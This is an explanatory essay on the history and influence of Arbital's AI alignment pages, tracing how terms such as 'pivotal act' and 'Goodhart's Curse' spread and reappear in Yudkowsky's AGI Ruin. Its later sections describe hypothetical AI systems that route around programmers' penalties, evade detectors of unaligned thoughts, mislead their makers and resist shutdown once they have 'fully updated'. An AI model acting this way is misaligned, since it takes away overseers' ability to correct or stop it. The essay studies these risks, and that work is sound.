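# The influence and reception of Arbital's AI alignment articles

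## What Arbital was and what its alignment pages contained

Arbital was a website of explanatory articles that a small company ran between 2015 and 2017. The programmer Alexei Andreev built it to a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most of the articles were about mathematics or AI alignment, and Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment ones. The company failed, but the site's public pages survive on LessWrong, a discussion forum that took them over in February 2025.

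AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Developers have to specify a goal or train one into the system, and a capable system may reach that goal in a way that nobody intended or would accept. Arbital's *By Editor*, an index of pages with a name beside each, briefly defines alignment as, roughly, building AI systems that it would be wise to switch on.

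### History

Yudkowsky first proposed the project to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organize knowledge with software, found that nearly all of them were defunct, and declined. In early January 2015 he changed his mind, reasoning that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. Most of the dates and figures for the company come from Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018). He wrote it from memory, at least a year after most of the events, though Yudkowsky and the two other team members reviewed it.

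Yudkowsky explained the site's purpose in *Solving online explanations*, an Arbital page that was also an appeal to investors. He argued that Wikipedia is good at answering questions like what Melbourne's population is, but poor at explaining ideas like Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Because readers have different backgrounds, an explanation written for a programmer is too hard for a high-school student, and one written for the student bores a mathematician. Adding more versions to an ordinary wiki would not solve this, because readers search for the obvious page name and would get lost among the subpages.

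Arbital was meant to have one page per concept, with versions for different readers and links to the concepts a reader needed first. The software could use those links to plot a reading path for each person. More ambitiously, Yudkowsky also hoped that a public argument would need to happen only once on the site, with its branches in one place and a record of who believed what. LessWrong's announcement of the 2025 move, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, describes the original idea as a "successor to Wikipedia".

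By the summer of 2015, Andreev understood the plan as five problems that the team would tackle roughly in order: explanations, debate, notifications, page ratings and user ratings. Yudkowsky's description of the project, from later that year, ran to 55 pages. The site opened as a private beta for MIRI at the end of 2015, but Andreev recalls that many months passed before people there other than Yudkowsky slowly began to use it.

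In 2016 the team turned to mathematics. They had mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but they thought that a site with only AI safety on it, most of it by Yudkowsky, would not be widely used and that its content would not be widely accepted. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April, and the group began recruiting people to write intuitive explanations of mathematical ideas. The Arbital front page from this period describes the site as "focused on math explanations", with other fields to follow. Andreev later thought the team's worry was out of date, since AI safety had become more respectable by 2018. He wrote that if he worked in the area again, he would go back to a site for Yudkowsky and others to explain AI safety.

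Arbital had few writers and readers. At the height of the mathematics period, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages every week. Andreev puts the readership at around 50 to 200 people a day, though he says he does not remember the number well. Most of those readers arrived through a redirect from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, so the number who went on to read about alignment must have been lower still, at least while the company was operating.

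In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time the team realized that the project was going badly. Hardly anyone would write the good mathematical explanations that almost everyone wanted to read. The three employees took over product decisions from Yudkowsky and rebuilt the site around "claims", pages that state a proposition and let users vote on it by giving a probability or a degree of agreement. Early in 2017 Andreev burned out, the three then disagreed about what to do next, and Rogstad and Zolayvar left.

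Andreev publicly described the failures in a 2017 post, *What's up with Arbital?*. He mentioned that Yudkowsky was still writing alignment pages on the site and relied heavily on its special features, so the alignment collection kept growing after the mathematics and debate projects had stalled. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a blogging platform called Arbital 2.0, then gave that up too and began closing the company. The software was to go to MIRI.

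The old site stayed online but deteriorated. In 2019 a reader called emmab published a plain copy of it in *arbital scrape* because the original had become too slow to use or search. By early 2025 nobody could register or log in. The LessWrong team then worked with MIRI to move the public pages and much of the site's functionality. Some features, including the reading paths and prerequisite lists, were moved only in a limited form that new pages cannot use.

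### How an alignment page is built

*Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) describes the features any page could have. Every page could have parents and children, and a child was supposed to be an essential component of its parent, as a chapter is of a textbook. A page listed its "requisites", the topics its author assumed the reader knew. Hovering over a link brought up a summary of the linked page. Readers could comment on a particular passage, and liking a page meant they thought it did its job well, whether or not they agreed with it.

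Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* shows what a complete alignment page looks like. It describes the tendency of an optimizing system, when its developers forbid one route to a goal, to take the most similar route that they did not forbid. The introduction states the claim in general terms and in symbols. A long imaginary example follows, in which programmers repeatedly patch the same AI. The next section sets out the preconditions under which the author expects the problem to appear, and gives tic-tac-toe as a case where it should not, because a person can check every square. The page then presents arguments, followed by consequences for how people should build AI. It ends with a link to the parent page, "Advanced safety", and the comments.

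In the comments, a reader addressed as Paul, presumably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, largely accepted the argument but doubted that reasonable researchers would build systems of the vulnerable kind. He and the person who replied tried to find exactly where they disagreed, and the reply ended with a promise to edit the article to say which sorts of AI the problem depends on. The first precondition on the page now covers this. A page in Yudkowsky's voice could therefore contain other people's objections, which makes it harder to credit the page to him alone.

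Few readers will have met pages quite like this elsewhere, and three of the site's devices need explaining.

- A **lens** is an alternative version of a page, which the reader opens as a tab. Andreev's example is the derivative in calculus: the main page might use limits and formal notation, while a lens explains the same idea with tangents and pictures.
- A **red link** points to a page that does not exist yet. Authors on Arbital used red links to mark an idea that still needed an explanation, and a good many of those explanations never came.
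- A **guarded term** is a technical term whose definition readers are asked not to stretch, because the author expects that somebody will be tempted to.

The reasoning behind guarded terms is clearest on LessWrong's page for "pivotal act", the guarded term for an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant wants to write a paper on unemployment among truck drivers, which is much easier to finish than work on controlling a machine smarter than its makers. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step is possible, but this kind of argument can make almost any topic count as relevant. The term is guarded to rule out such arguments, so that it refers only to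 the few events that would change the whole situation.

Other words got similar treatment without the label. Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment* reserves "value" for what programmers should want from an AI, and "utility" for a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, a numerical scale that represents an agent's consistent preferences over uncertain outcomes. "Optimization target" means whatever a process in fact tends to bring about, so even natural selection can have one. Yudkowsky was trying to settle a young field's vocabulary as well as teach the field, so one fairly concrete sign of influence would be whether other people adopted these words and kept their meanings.

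### The subjects and the writers

The alignment section seems to have grown out of lists. One of them, *Safety paradigm for advanced agents*, is a bare outline of well over a hundred headings. Its author wrote it during a research retreat and thought he might fill it in as Arbital pages. A commenter, apparently Andreev, objected that such a page shouldn't be necessary and that needing one meant the site's hierarchy feature had failed. Some of the headings did become articles, including "Programmer deception" and "Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI".

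*The tree of ai alignment on arbital*, a later compilation of the finished section's one-line summaries, shows the section's range. A large group of pages covers what kind of advanced AI to build: one that only answers questions, one that carries out limited tasks, or one that acts on its own without further direction. Others cover how to tell a machine what one wants, how to make it accept correction or shutdown, and whether a self-modifying system would keep its goals. Some pages discuss whether an AI's internal simulations of people could suffer. A fair number are about method, such as the advice to state openly which premises a safety plan depends on.

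The LessWrong team estimates that Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words for Arbital, mostly on subjects related to alignment. Arbital's index lists most of the alignment pages under his name. "Corrigibility", on AI that lets its developers correct it or switch it off, is listed under Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI and also wrote the site's guide to logarithms and many of its other mathematics pages. LessWrong names Christiano as the third main writer. More people contributed to the mathematics pages, including Patrick Stevens, Jaime Sevilla Molina, Kevin Clancy and Mark Chimes. Among the alignment pages, Yudkowsky's "The rocket alignment problem", which imagines people discussing space travel the way they discuss AI, comes second in Arbital's *By Likes* list, surrounded by mathematics pages.

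With the import, LessWrong's team published a reading list, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025). The original pages had no set order. The team picked about twenty that it found most engaging and valuable, then ordered them using its own taste and feedback from paid test readers. The published list has 38 entries in two tiers of nineteen, the second for harder pages or those of narrower interest. The first tier includes "Nearest unblocked strategy" and "Pivotal Act". The second includes "Goodhart's Curse", Yudkowsky's name for the way optimizing an imperfect measure tends to select cases where the measure is wrong. Seven of the entries are not really about alignment: two concern Bayes' rule, three are pure mathematics, one is an economics primer for AI researchers, and the last is Yudkowsky's page on the purpose of Arbital.

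According to a footnote, neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection or its order. The list is good evidence of what one forum's staff admired in 2025, but weak evidence of what mattered to anyone in 2017. The team thought that most of the material had not found the readership it deserved. Arbital used "context disaster" for an AI that behaves well in training and badly once it is more capable or in a new setting. According to one of the list's descriptions, the current word is "misgeneralization".

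### What would count as influence

Many of the ideas on these pages came from earlier work. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 about coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew and understood more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, in a 2012 paper, so people who argue from it today may not have relied on Arbital. The alignment pages acknowledge some of this earlier work. They use Bostrom's word "genie" for an AI that carries out tasks, and they recommend his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the best book-length introduction to the field.

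Yudkowsky's share of the writing makes the pages' influence hard to trace in another way. He published in many other places and talked constantly with the researchers most likely to adopt his terms, so they could have picked up a term from him without reading the Arbital page that defined it. If one of his later essays repeats an Arbital argument, that shows he still believed it, and perhaps that he had worked it out on Arbital, but not that the page persuaded anyone.

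The best evidence of the alignment pages' influence would be a term or distinction that first appeared on Arbital and that people outside Yudkowsky's circle later used in the same sense, citing the page. Such evidence is rare. Weaker evidence includes looser uses of the terms, close resemblances between texts, and the recollections of people who read the pages or helped build the site. One has to judge from these whether the pages changed how people name and argue about alignment problems, beyond what Yudkowsky and his colleagues would have changed without them.

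## How two Arbital terms were used and cited: pivotal act and Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky coined both terms and explained them on Arbital. "Pivotal act" became common in discussions of AI strategy, though most people who use it seem not to have read its Arbital page. "Goodhart's Curse" is much rarer, but at least one paper cites its page and bases an argument on it.

### The definition of a pivotal act

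Arbital's page originally applied its billion-year test to "pivotal" events whether they saved the world or destroyed it. An unaligned AI taking over the universe was pivotal, and so was raising human intelligence far beyond that of today's smartest people. Curing cancer was not, because it would leave the AI alignment problem unchanged. Yudkowsky considered a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies a borderline case.

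He wanted the term mainly for thinking about AI with limited abilities. Google Maps is safe in the relevant sense, but nobody can use it to change humanity's prospects. A designer therefore has to find a task large enough to matter, yet narrow enough that an AI restricted to it would be much safer to build. In one of the page's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed. The copies still have to solve the alignment problem, but they no longer have to race everyone else to do it.

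In conversation, people mostly used "pivotal" only for good events. In late 2021, a LessWrong commenter pointed out that the old definition, which also included bad events, made it confusing to ask how hard pivotal acts are, since destroying the world is probably far easier than saving it. Yudkowsky had suggested "pivotal achievement" for the good events, but few people adopted it. With his agreement, the commenter edited the Arbital page on November 16, 2021, and added a note that researchers' usage had already shifted. A "pivotal act" now had to be good, an "existential catastrophe" was its bad counterpart, and "astronomically significant event" covered both. It is odd for a guarded term to be redefined this way, although the edit did narrow its meaning.

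Raemon, a LessWrong writer, recalls in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) first hearing people discuss pivotal acts in 2020, five years after the Arbital page appeared, and hearing the term much more often once MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon thought that most people had picked up the meaning from context and never read the article. That is one person's impression, but other evidence fits it. A commenter on the post opened the Arbital page, gave up partway through, and decided to keep using the term as other people did. Johannes C. Mayer complained in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) that many people took the term to mean using advanced AI to take over the world.

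Raemon complained that people had stretched "pivotal act" to cover anything that causes a delay of some years or decades in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Someone replied that a delay could qualify if there was also a plan for using the time.

People who defended the strict definition could also get it wrong. Thomas Cederborg, one of the writers listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* tag page, published a post about an AI that shuts down its competitors without gaining much time. The post's original title called this a pivotal act. A commenter objected that a pivotal act has to buy ample time and that people should protect the definition. Another reader then quoted the example of the fifty researchers, which shows that a drastic improvement in the odds is enough. Cederborg changed the title anyway. Some people treat the Arbital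 page as an authority when they disagree about what the term means, though few may learn the term there.

### Objections to pivotal acts

One commenter on Raemon's post proposed dropping the term "pivotal act" because they thought it divides the range of possible actions artificially and encourages people to look for heroic ones. Engineers usually make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defense rather than one strong intervention, so that a failure in one place does not spread.

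The Arbital page is vulnerable to this objection. It compares the future to a deck of cards, in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a bad one. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Increasing the chance of a red ace by a single percentage point, from 50% to 51%, would not count, though Yudkowsky considered such a gain very valuable. Forty improvements of that size could raise the chance from 50% to 90%, but someone looking only for pivotal acts would pass over all of them.

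A defender of the term replied that the objection was too general, because people could raise it in any situation, including one where a single decisive act really was necessary. The defender argued that AGI is new, so the lack of pivotal acts in the past is little evidence about it, and could see no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate action. The critic thought that such a path might exist. If aligned systems perform better, as the critic thought they may, developers will increasingly want them. Pressures like this could change the world's course without any event that looks decisive at the time, though the critic did not claim that they would be sufficient. The two disagreed about how AI development is likely to go, so a better definition would not have settled the dispute. Raemon was unsure who was right, but thought that people who reject the idea should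 stop using the term instead of diluting it.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized one plan that people had attached to the term. Under this plan, the first group to develop a safe AGI would use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, for example by hacking competitors or destroying their hardware. Critch had heard dozens of people make the argument for this plan, and at least a dozen had seriously advocated such acts.

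Critch accepted the argument for force's premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he didn't think it followed that the first group has to stop them itself. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who previously doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch thought the argument overlooked this because it assumed that the company that got ahead must do all the work.

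Critch also thought that the intention would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A group planning to attack its competitors would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and its own members would distrust each other more as it grew. Its rivals would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Critch did want humanity to have some means of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, but he did not want AGI developers to be the ones planning it.

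Commenters replied that the people he criticized were not committing a fallacy but were pessimistic about persuading governments or the United Nations. They argued that "humanity should do X" is not a plan for someone who cannot get humanity to do X. Another commenter said that a group with unlimited technical ability or unlimited political power would not need the other, but that any realistic strategy needs some of both.

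Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposed a pivotal process as an alternative to a single pivotal act. He imagined an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that disable any equipment apparently running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if many states and companies each put part of it in place. Critch expected the process to be safer and to cause less alarm.

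Yudkowsky replied in the comments and asked who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had used "burn all GPUs" (the chips that run AI) as his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures are. A proposal can sound less frightening simply because its author has left it vague. Another reply to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* welcomed processes as candidates but objected to ruling out acts before anyone had compared them properly.

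Much of what Critch attacked is not in Arbital's definition, which does not require force. He quoted Yudkowsky's later essay AGI Ruin, not the Arbital page, and otherwise relied on what people had told him. But he used Arbital's adjective, "pivotal", to name his alternative. People who opposed the strategy that many associated with the word had come to find it useful, which is better evidence of influence than agreement among Yudkowsky's colleagues would be.

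### How Goodhart's Curse works

Goodhart's Curse combines two older ideas. One is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital's page gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code, a poor way to get good programs.

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that can occur even when nobody games the measure. Suppose a person estimates the value of many options, with errors as likely to be too high as too low, and picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is probably too high, so the option will tend to be worse than the person expects. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

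Yudkowsky applied this to an AI that maximizes a measure, *U*, on behalf of people who truly value *V*. When it searches for very high values of *U*, the AI will tend to find places where *U* is higher than *V*, even if it has no wish to exploit its designers' mistakes. A more powerful AI searches more possibilities, so it can find smaller and rarer errors.

Making the AI treat *U* as an estimate of some target *T*, which it can learn more about, is an obvious remedy, but according to the page it can fail because the designers may have defined *T* wrongly. Suppose they define it by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people shouting "stop" as useful evidence and behaves cautiously. Later it scans a brain and works out exactly what *T* is, and *T* as defined is highest when people are on heroin. The AI now ignores the shouting, because it has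 nothing left to learn about *T*. This argument goes well beyond Goodhart's law, so a later author who used it would have a particular reason to credit Arbital.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) cites the Goodhart's Curse page but uses only the basic version of the curse. Worley wanted researchers to choose assumptions that would make them less likely to trust an alignment scheme that fails. For example, it seems more cautious not to assume that an AGI will have a mind. Methods that engage with its understanding of the world will fail if it has no mind, whereas methods that work on its algorithms and behavior should work either way.

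Worley then reversed this answer because of Goodhart's Curse. Developers who adjust an AI's algorithm select for the appearance of alignment, and an AI that infers values from people's behavior selects for a model that fits that behavior well. In both cases, Worley argued, the system will diverge from what people value, so researchers should design for AI with minds despite the extra risk. The argument depends heavily on the Arbital idea, but it is not very convincing, because people who try to align an AI by engaging with its mind must also judge their success by what they can observe, so the curse should affect them too.

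### When optimization does harm

Worley's version of the curse is also stronger than Yudkowsky's. In it, even weakly optimizing for a measure makes people more likely to miss their real target. When Worley made a similar argument on LessWrong, one reader objected that the optimizer's curse leaves an optimizer disappointed but still better off than a non-optimizer. Another reader imagined an AI that can rank options but cannot estimate how good any of them is. It would make the same choices as an ordinary AI, but could not be disappointed because it has no expectations.

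A simple case supports these readers. Suppose the true values *V* of 1,000 options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score *U* is *V* plus an independent error with the same distribution. *V* then accounts for half the variance of *U*, so the best estimate of an option's true value is half its score. The highest score will be about 4.58 on average, and the expected true value of that option is about 2.29. The optimizer's choice therefore has an expected shortfall of about 2.29 relative to its score, but a random choice would have an expected value of 0. With a million options, the expected shortfall and the expected true value both grow to about 3.44.

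Yudkowsky acknowledges on his page that choosing the highest measure is the best strategy in cases like this, and that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. But in another example on the page, choosing the highest estimate does worse than choosing at random. Five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who takes the highest estimate will choose a bad action about nine times in ten and average roughly −$17, compared with −$5 for a random choice. The AI that can only rank options would make the same mistake if it relied on the same estimates. An optimizer could correct for this by giving less weight to the uncertain estimates, but only if it knew how uncertain they were.

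Two later papers give a more general account. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens to the true goal as people select an ever smaller top share of options, ranked by the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied cases in which the error depends on the goal. The results depend a good deal on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. The table shows some of the results.

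| True goal | Error in the measure | Average goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, though the measure becomes less informative |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off below 1 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Heavy-tailed (power law) | Rises, then falls back to the average for all options |
| Exponential, with a minimum of 0 | Heavy-tailed, and typically larger when the goal is low | Falls toward 0 |

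When errors are heavy-tailed and the goal has an upper limit, an extremely high score almost always comes from an enormous error and provides hardly any information about the goal. Strict selection can then be worse than moderate selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of options could be counterproductive.

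Even so, strict selection is no worse on average than a random choice as long as the error is independent of the goal, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of a high score. Optimization can do worse than chance only if bad options tend to have larger errors, as in Yudkowsky's example with the $100 standard deviation. The objection to Worley therefore holds for independent errors but not for errors in general. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that the heaviness of the error's tail does not determine the outcome by itself. In their example of a heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal, a somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

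It is hard to know which case a real AI would face. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue, somewhat speculatively, that heavy tails are likely when an algorithm changes the people or systems it learns from. They simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the designers' measure gave a true satisfaction score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the setting that satisfied users most.

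### Who credits the page

These two papers partly supply the conditions that Yudkowsky's page said were missing, but neither cites Arbital. Both start from Goodhart's law and cite *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) for an earlier analysis. That paper's "regressional Goodhart" is essentially the worked example above, in which a measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. Worley treats "regressional Goodhart" as another name for Goodhart's Curse.

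Manheim and Garrabrant don't mention Yudkowsky's page, although Garrabrant worked at MIRI. They cite Gregory Lewis's 2014 LessWrong post "Why the tails come apart", which predates Arbital, for the same idea. Of the four papers on Goodhart effects discussed here, only Worley's credits the page, and the two most recent use neither Yudkowsky's name for the problem nor his argument about uncertain targets. Writers seem to have come to prefer other names to "Goodhart's Curse", much as "misgeneralization" replaced "context disaster".

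Citations are a poor guide to the influence of a term that spreads through conversation, and forum writers often see no need for them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain in a footnote that the verb "Goodharting" emerged informally among AI researchers, but name no source. A count of papers citing Arbital would miss most of the argument over pivotal acts. But a missing citation is not evidence of hidden influence. Garrabrant may have discussed Yudkowsky's version with him at MIRI, or he may have needed only Lewis's post, and the paper's references would look the same in both cases.

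## Arbital arguments that reappear in AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities

AGI Ruin, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, is the obvious text to check for unacknowledged influence from Arbital's alignment pages. He had failed several times to write a well-organized version, so he published what he called a poorly organized list of rants. It has three preliminary points followed by 43 numbered ones.

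Yudkowsky's central claim in the list, made in point 3, is that developers must succeed at alignment the first time they run an AI capable of killing everyone, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. He does not claim that alignment is impossible, and thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would also accept an AI that carried out a decisive task as long as its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%.

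### Nearest unblocked strategy

Several points in the list resemble the argument on Arbital's "Nearest unblocked strategy" page, although the phrase never appears in the list. The page's main example is an AI whose programmers have given it the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power, and as it learns more about the world, it starts planning to give people heroin.

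The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 points for giving anyone heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it plans research into a new one. They write a broader rule against forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin. After they forbid that too, it tries to pay humans to do it, and later plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. One more penalty sends it back to the garbage, and the problem seems solved. But the AI keeps improving until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then finds that it could alter people's brains to produce enormous quantities of natural opiates, and look after their twitching bodies.

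In symbols, the AI starts with a utility function *U*₁, and its best available plan is *X*₁. The programmers dislike *X*₁, so they add a penalty *P*₁, giving *U*₂ = *U*₁ + *P*₁, and the best available plan is now harmless. When the AI can consider more plans, the best one under *U*₂ is *X*₂, which differs from *X*₁ just enough to avoid the penalty. The programmers then need another penalty, *P*₂, and so on.

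Suppose heroin scores 90 under *U*₁, an undiscovered drug scores 89, and telling jokes scores 5. The penalty lowers heroin's score to −10, so the AI tells jokes and the patch appears to work. But the undiscovered drug still scores 89, so the AI will switch to that drug as soon as it thinks of it.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever best achieves a goal, so that its reason for choosing the blocked plan also favors similar plans. The domain must be too rich for people to list all those plans, unlike tic-tac-toe. And the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess is complicated, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because its programmers can define a win exactly. A bad early program might still show the problem if it kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, since forbidding this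 might make it throw the queen onto the left edge.

Yudkowsky argues that even a capable AI can't be expected to get the idea after a few corrections, because the idea seems simple only to people. "Poisonous" is one word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated, and he thinks "not in a bad way" is at least as complex. This reply has held up less well than the rest of the argument, because language models learn a great deal about what people mean from ordinary text. But an AI can understand a request without having it as a goal, and the AI in the example may know that its programmers would object to cocaine.

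Yudkowsky recommends that an AI choose only from kinds of plans that people have explicitly approved. The usual alternative, a list of forbidden plans, allows every plan not on it, and the number of unlisted plans available to the AI grows each time it improves.

Christiano largely agreed with the page and took the problem as a reason not to build an AI with an explicit, directly defined goal. When he said he did not expect some problem to arise, he meant that any design with that problem would probably be unworkable for many other reasons too, whereas Yudkowsky would call the same problem serious. Christiano suggested that AI researchers who dismissed such problems might similarly mean that sophisticated AI would not have explicit goals.

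Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the reply, expected the AI systems that matter to search a rich space of options for the best one. He guessed that Christiano didn't expect this, because Christiano had proposed "approval agents", which take whatever actions their overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would do the same kind of search once someone worked out the details. Christiano may not have changed Yudkowsky's mind about future AI, but he got him to state what the argument depends on, since the edit Yudkowsky promised covered essentially the three conditions above.

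### Shared names and shared arguments

AGI Ruin has more of Arbital's arguments than of its names.

| Arbital idea | Related points in AGI Ruin | Does the name appear? | How similar is the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality and instrumental convergence | −3 | Yes | Yudkowsky assumes it and sends beginners elsewhere |
| Pivotal act | 6, 7, 11, 30 | Yes | Similar, but more pessimistic |
| Corrigibility | 23, 24 | Yes | Nearly the same |
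| Context disaster | 10, 12 | No | Nearly the same, in the language of machine learning |
| Nearest unblocked strategy | 12, 14, 27 | No | Similar, though patches can fail in other ways |
| Goodhart's Curse | 20 | No | Related, but about systematic errors |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that certain aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal. Point 23 applies it to corrigibility with the line "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues more fully that an AI whose utility function differs enough from what its makers value has reason to stop them from changing that function, mislead them about its goals, and keep them from shutting it down.

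In point 24, Yudkowsky warns against confusing two approaches to alignment. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so nobody would need to correct it. He thinks those values are too complicated to teach on the first try. The second is to build an AI that does not fully share its developers' values but lets them correct it. He compares this to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, then getting it to say, as an exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold for familiar problems but would probably fail on very different ones.

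"AGI Ruin" is more pessimistic about pivotal acts than Arbital. On Arbital, Yudkowsky looked for a narrow task that a safer AI could do. In point 7 of "AGI Ruin", he argues that no AI too weak to be dangerous could stop everyone else from destroying the world. He compares an AI that can perform a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. He also doesn't expect anyone to check such an AI's plans fully beforehand. In point 30, he argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain. This makes Arbital's advice about approved kinds of plans less reassuring, since people might approve a kind of plan without foreseeing what a particular plan of that kind would do.

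Point 12 includes a warning that problems may return after a first patch suppresses them, which fits the heroin story well. Point 14 is less similar. In it, Yudkowsky imagines developers training an AI, in a toy setting, not to overthrow its programmers, and he expects this to produce incoherent local patches that would break in a superintelligence. In the heroin story the patches never break, because the AI obeys each one exactly and finds something the patch does not cover.

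The difference arises because the Arbital example assumes the programmers can write a goal into the AI and edit it. In points 16 to 19, Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to give a chosen goal to a system trained by modern methods. His evidence is that natural selection favored people strictly by how well they passed on their genes, yet people do not pursue that as their goal, and they invented contraception. The programmers of the happiness AI would therefore have a problem before the first penalty, because they could not be sure that its goal was happiness.

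Point 27 is much closer to the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, with a detector in place of the penalty. If developers train an AI against a detector of unaligned thoughts, they partly get fewer such thoughts and partly get unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Here the training process searches for ways around the detector, so the problem can arise even if the AI is not trying to hide anything.

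In point 20, Yudkowsky argues that people who rate an AI's behavior make systematic, predictable errors, so an AI that perfectly learned and maximized their ratings would kill them. This restates only part of the Arbital argument about Goodhart's Curse, because point 20 depends on systematic errors, while Goodhart's Curse can arise from purely random ones.

A small example in point 36 is perhaps the best evidence that Yudkowsky reused old material. The Arbital page's exception, "logical Tic-Tac-Toe", reappears in AGI Ruin as a game in which a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human. He contrasts it with manipulating the human mind, which people understand too poorly to defend. Both passages rely on the difference between a tiny domain and a rich one, though the list has no term for this distinction.

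None of this shows that the pages influenced anyone else, and most of the shared terms are older than Arbital. Bostrom's 2012 paper on orthogonality also covered instrumental convergence, and MIRI introduced "corrigibility" in a 2014 paper. "Pivotal act" is an exception, and "strategic awareness", which appears in point 31 and has its own Arbital page, may be another.

Yudkowsky did not think that his way of reasoning had spread. In point 41 he complains that nobody else had written such a list, although he had been busy with other things for about five years, roughly the time since Arbital's decline. He thinks that a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written the list without prompting, and he saw no sign of one. This is a harsh test of the Arbital pages' influence, because a reader could have learned a lot from them and used it in research without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism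 or wanting to compile his reasons for it.

### Fully updated deference

One of Arbital's more technical arguments reached its intended readers. In it, Yudkowsky criticizes a plan for making an AI accept shutdown by leaving it uncertain about its own utility function. When people try to shut it down, the AI is meant to conclude that they know something it does not. LessWrong's team put the page with this argument in the second tier of *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*.

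In Arbital's example, the AI gives equal probability to three candidate functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃. It starts to favor *U*₁, then sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and concludes that *U*₁ must be wrong. *U*₂ and *U*₃ are now equally likely. Suppose the AI's best compromise would score 50 out of 100 under either function, but people left to themselves would score 60 under whichever is correct. The AI then prefers to let them shut it down, even if it is much better at optimizing than they are.

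But the AI can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then optimize that function itself, for a score of perhaps 95. Once it has "fully updated" on the evidence, like the brain-scanning AI in the Goodhart's Curse example, it has no more reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

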